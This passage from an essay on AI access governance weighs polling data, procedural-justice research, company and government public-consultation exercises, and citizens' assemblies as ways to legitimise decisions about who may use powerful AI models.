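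Americans are much more supportive of denying access to rivals. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 71% said keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's advantage mattered more than letting developers innovate and bring AI's benefits to the public. Sixty-four percent supported controls on sharing AI with China, Russia and other adversaries. Neither question covers the June directive, which also shut out ordinary people from allied countries such as France.

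Opinion on working with friendly countries is less settled. Vigers and Lall found that 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad group of allies, and only 14% wanted it to work alone. In the Fox poll, 51% would coordinate regulation with other countries and 49% would act independently. Fathom found that support for international coordination on very advanced AI falls sharply when people are told that the United States would give up some control. This matters for proposals to give foreign hospitals and governments a real say, which would require Americans to give up some control.

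A better survey would describe the trade-off. Researchers could tell people that a model finds software flaws and that 50 organisations will get it three months before everyone else, then ask whether they would accept this if their local hospital was not among the 50. Researchers could then ask the same people whether their answer would change if the hospital could appeal.

### Surveys outside the United States

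Most people surveyed in other countries also want someone other than companies in charge of AI. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026) describes a spring 2024 survey in which a majority in each of 11 countries wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom. The survey predates Mythos Preview by two years, so fear of that model cannot explain the result.

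The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 3,500 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That is close to Verasight's 80%, though the UK question set a stricter test for when officials could act. About three in five Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, according to *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, October 2026).

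People who prefer governments to companies may still not accept the American government. In spring 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively (*How People Around the World View AI*, 2025). In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 53% trusted the European Union, but only 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. A year later, the US government cut off Fable 5 for people in all of those countries. Pew's figures predate that directive, so they don't measure the reaction to it, but they suggest that Washington had little goodwill when it issued the directive.

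### Why people accept decisions that go against them

A survey about oversight in general cannot show whether a hospital would accept a refusal. The psychologist Tom Tyler studied a similar problem with courts and the police. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago about their dealings with legal authorities, and about 800 of them again a year later. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly were more likely to regard them as legitimate, even if they had lost, and fair treatment mattered more to this judgement than winning did.

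Tyler and his colleagues found that people's sense of fairness depends on whether they can give their side before the decision, and whether the decider is neutral, applies rules consistently, treats them with respect and has motives they can trust. A developer that sends a hospital a one-line refusal provides none of this, but could provide most of it with little extra effort by sending a letter that explains its reasons and offers a right of appeal.

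In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) ran an experiment in which students received a work target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some only after the experimenter had announced it and would not change it, and some not at all. The students who commented before the target was set thought the process fairest, but those who commented too late to change it still thought the process fairer than those who could not comment. This is worrying because a developer could invite comments on its access rules, ignore them all, and still win more acceptance than if it had not asked.

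Other researchers think Tyler's effect is smaller than it first appeared. In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) ran many experiments on public decisions. Fair procedures helped, but people's acceptance of a decision depended by far the most on whether they liked the outcome. By this account, many hospitals that were refused would be unhappy even with a good appeals process, and a developer that approved everyone could seem legitimate without any process.

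Martin and Waldman (2022), in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, showed people short descriptions of companies' algorithmic decisions, varying the importance of the decision, the data, the safeguards and the result. Notices and impact statements, which companies commonly use, did not generally make a decision seem more legitimate. A right to appeal did help when the result was bad, but it did not make a decision based on something arbitrary, such as the day of the week, seem legitimate. If this also holds for decisions about access to AI, publishing a safety framework will increase public acceptance less than letting people appeal.

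In another experiment, Pan and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users decisions about whether to remove posts and varied who had supposedly made them. Users considered panels of experts more legitimate than algorithms or juries of ordinary users. Whether they agreed with a decision affected their judgments of legitimacy more than who had made it. The preference for experts matches the surveys and suggests that a citizens' jury would not automatically win the public's confidence.

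Neither experiment dealt with access to a powerful model, where a refusal can leave an applicant open to attack. A developer could test that case directly by sending some refused applicants its usual letter and others a letter with full reasons. All of them would have the same right to appeal, and outside researchers would ask both groups a month later whether the decision was fair.

### Forums where people learn first

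Since 56% of Verasight's respondents knew too little to judge the Fable 5 dispute, an ordinary poll may be the wrong way to ask the public about it. The organisers of a deliberative forum recruit a cross-section of the public, usually by lottery. Members read balanced briefings, question experts who disagree, and talk in small groups before they answer. Their answers show what people might think if they had time to study the problem. But the people who write the briefings and pick the experts can influence the result.

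AI companies have consulted the public in various ways since 2023, not always through discussion. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, but they could not reply to one another. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the resulting principles and found it somewhat less biased than a comparison model that used the company's own. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the list it uses for Claude.

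OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme paid ten outside teams $100,000 each to experiment with ways of consulting the public. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind it. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, compared their answers with its written rules, and adopted some of the changes they suggested.

The table shows who took part in these and three other exercises and what influence they had.

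| Exercise | Who took part | Subject | What happened to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI (2023) | About 1,000 Americans | Principles for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model and later adopted one principle |
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs (2023) | Ten teams, each with its own participants | Ways to consult people about how AI should behave | OpenAI set up a team to continue the work |
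| Meta's Community Forum (2023) | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should behave | Meta treated it as advice |
| Taiwan's online assembly (2024) | 447 people | Fake and fraudulent online content | Parliament passed a law against online fraud that year |
| Stanford's industry-wide forum (2025) | Members of the public, with companies including Meta and Cohere as sponsors | How AI agents should act for their users | Advice to the companies |

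None of these exercises decided whether to release a model or who could use it. Almost all of them were about how a model should behave once people have it. A company can more easily involve the public in that question, because it can adopt one principle and ignore another without delaying a product. No public forum is known to have had a role in the access decisions of 2026.

Taiwan's assembly, which the government convened, had the most influence. Officials recruited members by texting 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers, and the members then discussed the problem online in small groups. Their proposals helped shape a law that made platforms responsible for checking who pays for advertisements, though legislators still had to vote for it.

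### An assembly on access

A citizens' assembly would be too slow to judge each new model, but it could set the rules in advance. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly spent five weekends over about five months on abortion, whereas the government's review of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Ordinary people would be poorly placed to measure how well a model finds software flaws, but they could reasonably decide whether hospitals should come before banks, how long partners may keep a head start, and how much extra risk to foreign clinics is acceptable for a faster repair at home.

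Suppose a legislature convened such an assembly and invited evidence from the developer, a hospital that had been refused access, a maintainer of open-source software and a security agency. The assembly might recommend that a tenth of early-access places go to organisations with weak defences, regardless of what they can pay. The legislature could write that into law, which would give an appeals panel a rule to enforce. Officials could then apply the rule to each new model within a few days.

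The body that convenes a citizens' assembly can easily ignore its recommendations. In 2019 France recruited 150 citizens to propose climate policies, and President Macron promised to pass their proposals on "without filter". His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the members gave it poor marks at their last meeting. A body that convenes an assembly should therefore commit beforehand to adopting each recommendation or explaining publicly why not, as Abiri proposes. A developer could make the same commitment about its own access rules, but it would still choose the questions the assembly considers.

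The Irish case shows how an assembly can inform a change in the law while voters keep the authority to make it. Nearly two-thirds of the members recommended legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved a change to the constitution.

An assembly has one advantage over an election when a decision crosses borders, because organisers could recruit members in Nairobi, Karachi and Lisbon as well as Ohio, while nobody can hold a world vote on GPT-6 Astra. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic in 2023, has since run online dialogues with people in dozens of countries. Kenyan members of such an assembly would not be elected representatives and could not bind Kenya's government, but they could tell a developer things its American partners are unlikely to know, such as how long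 a clinic in Nairobi takes to install a fix.

### From acceptance to a right to decide

When 80% of Americans support a power to block risky models, Congress has a good reason to create one, but the poll does not itself give that power to the Commerce Department. People who answer a poll have not been told that their answers will authorise anyone, and they cannot withdraw their answers later if the official turns out to be careless. In elections and lawmaking, people know that officials are being authorised and can later withdraw that authority, at least if they are citizens.

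Acceptance is even weaker evidence when people know little about the decision. Even if most of Verasight's respondents had sided with Anthropic in June, the company could not have claimed a mandate, because few of them could have known what the bypass did. Approval is stronger evidence when it comes from people who have seen the reasons for a decision, especially if the decision went against some of them. If most of the hospitals that were refused access read the developer's evidence and still thought the process fair, that would be a good sign that the developer applied its rules honestly. Lind's findings with students suggest that even this could mislead, so someone would also have to check whether appeals ever change anything.

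Only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions. This seriously weakens any developer's claim that the public has tacitly agreed to let it decide, but it does not prove that the companies have no right to decide.
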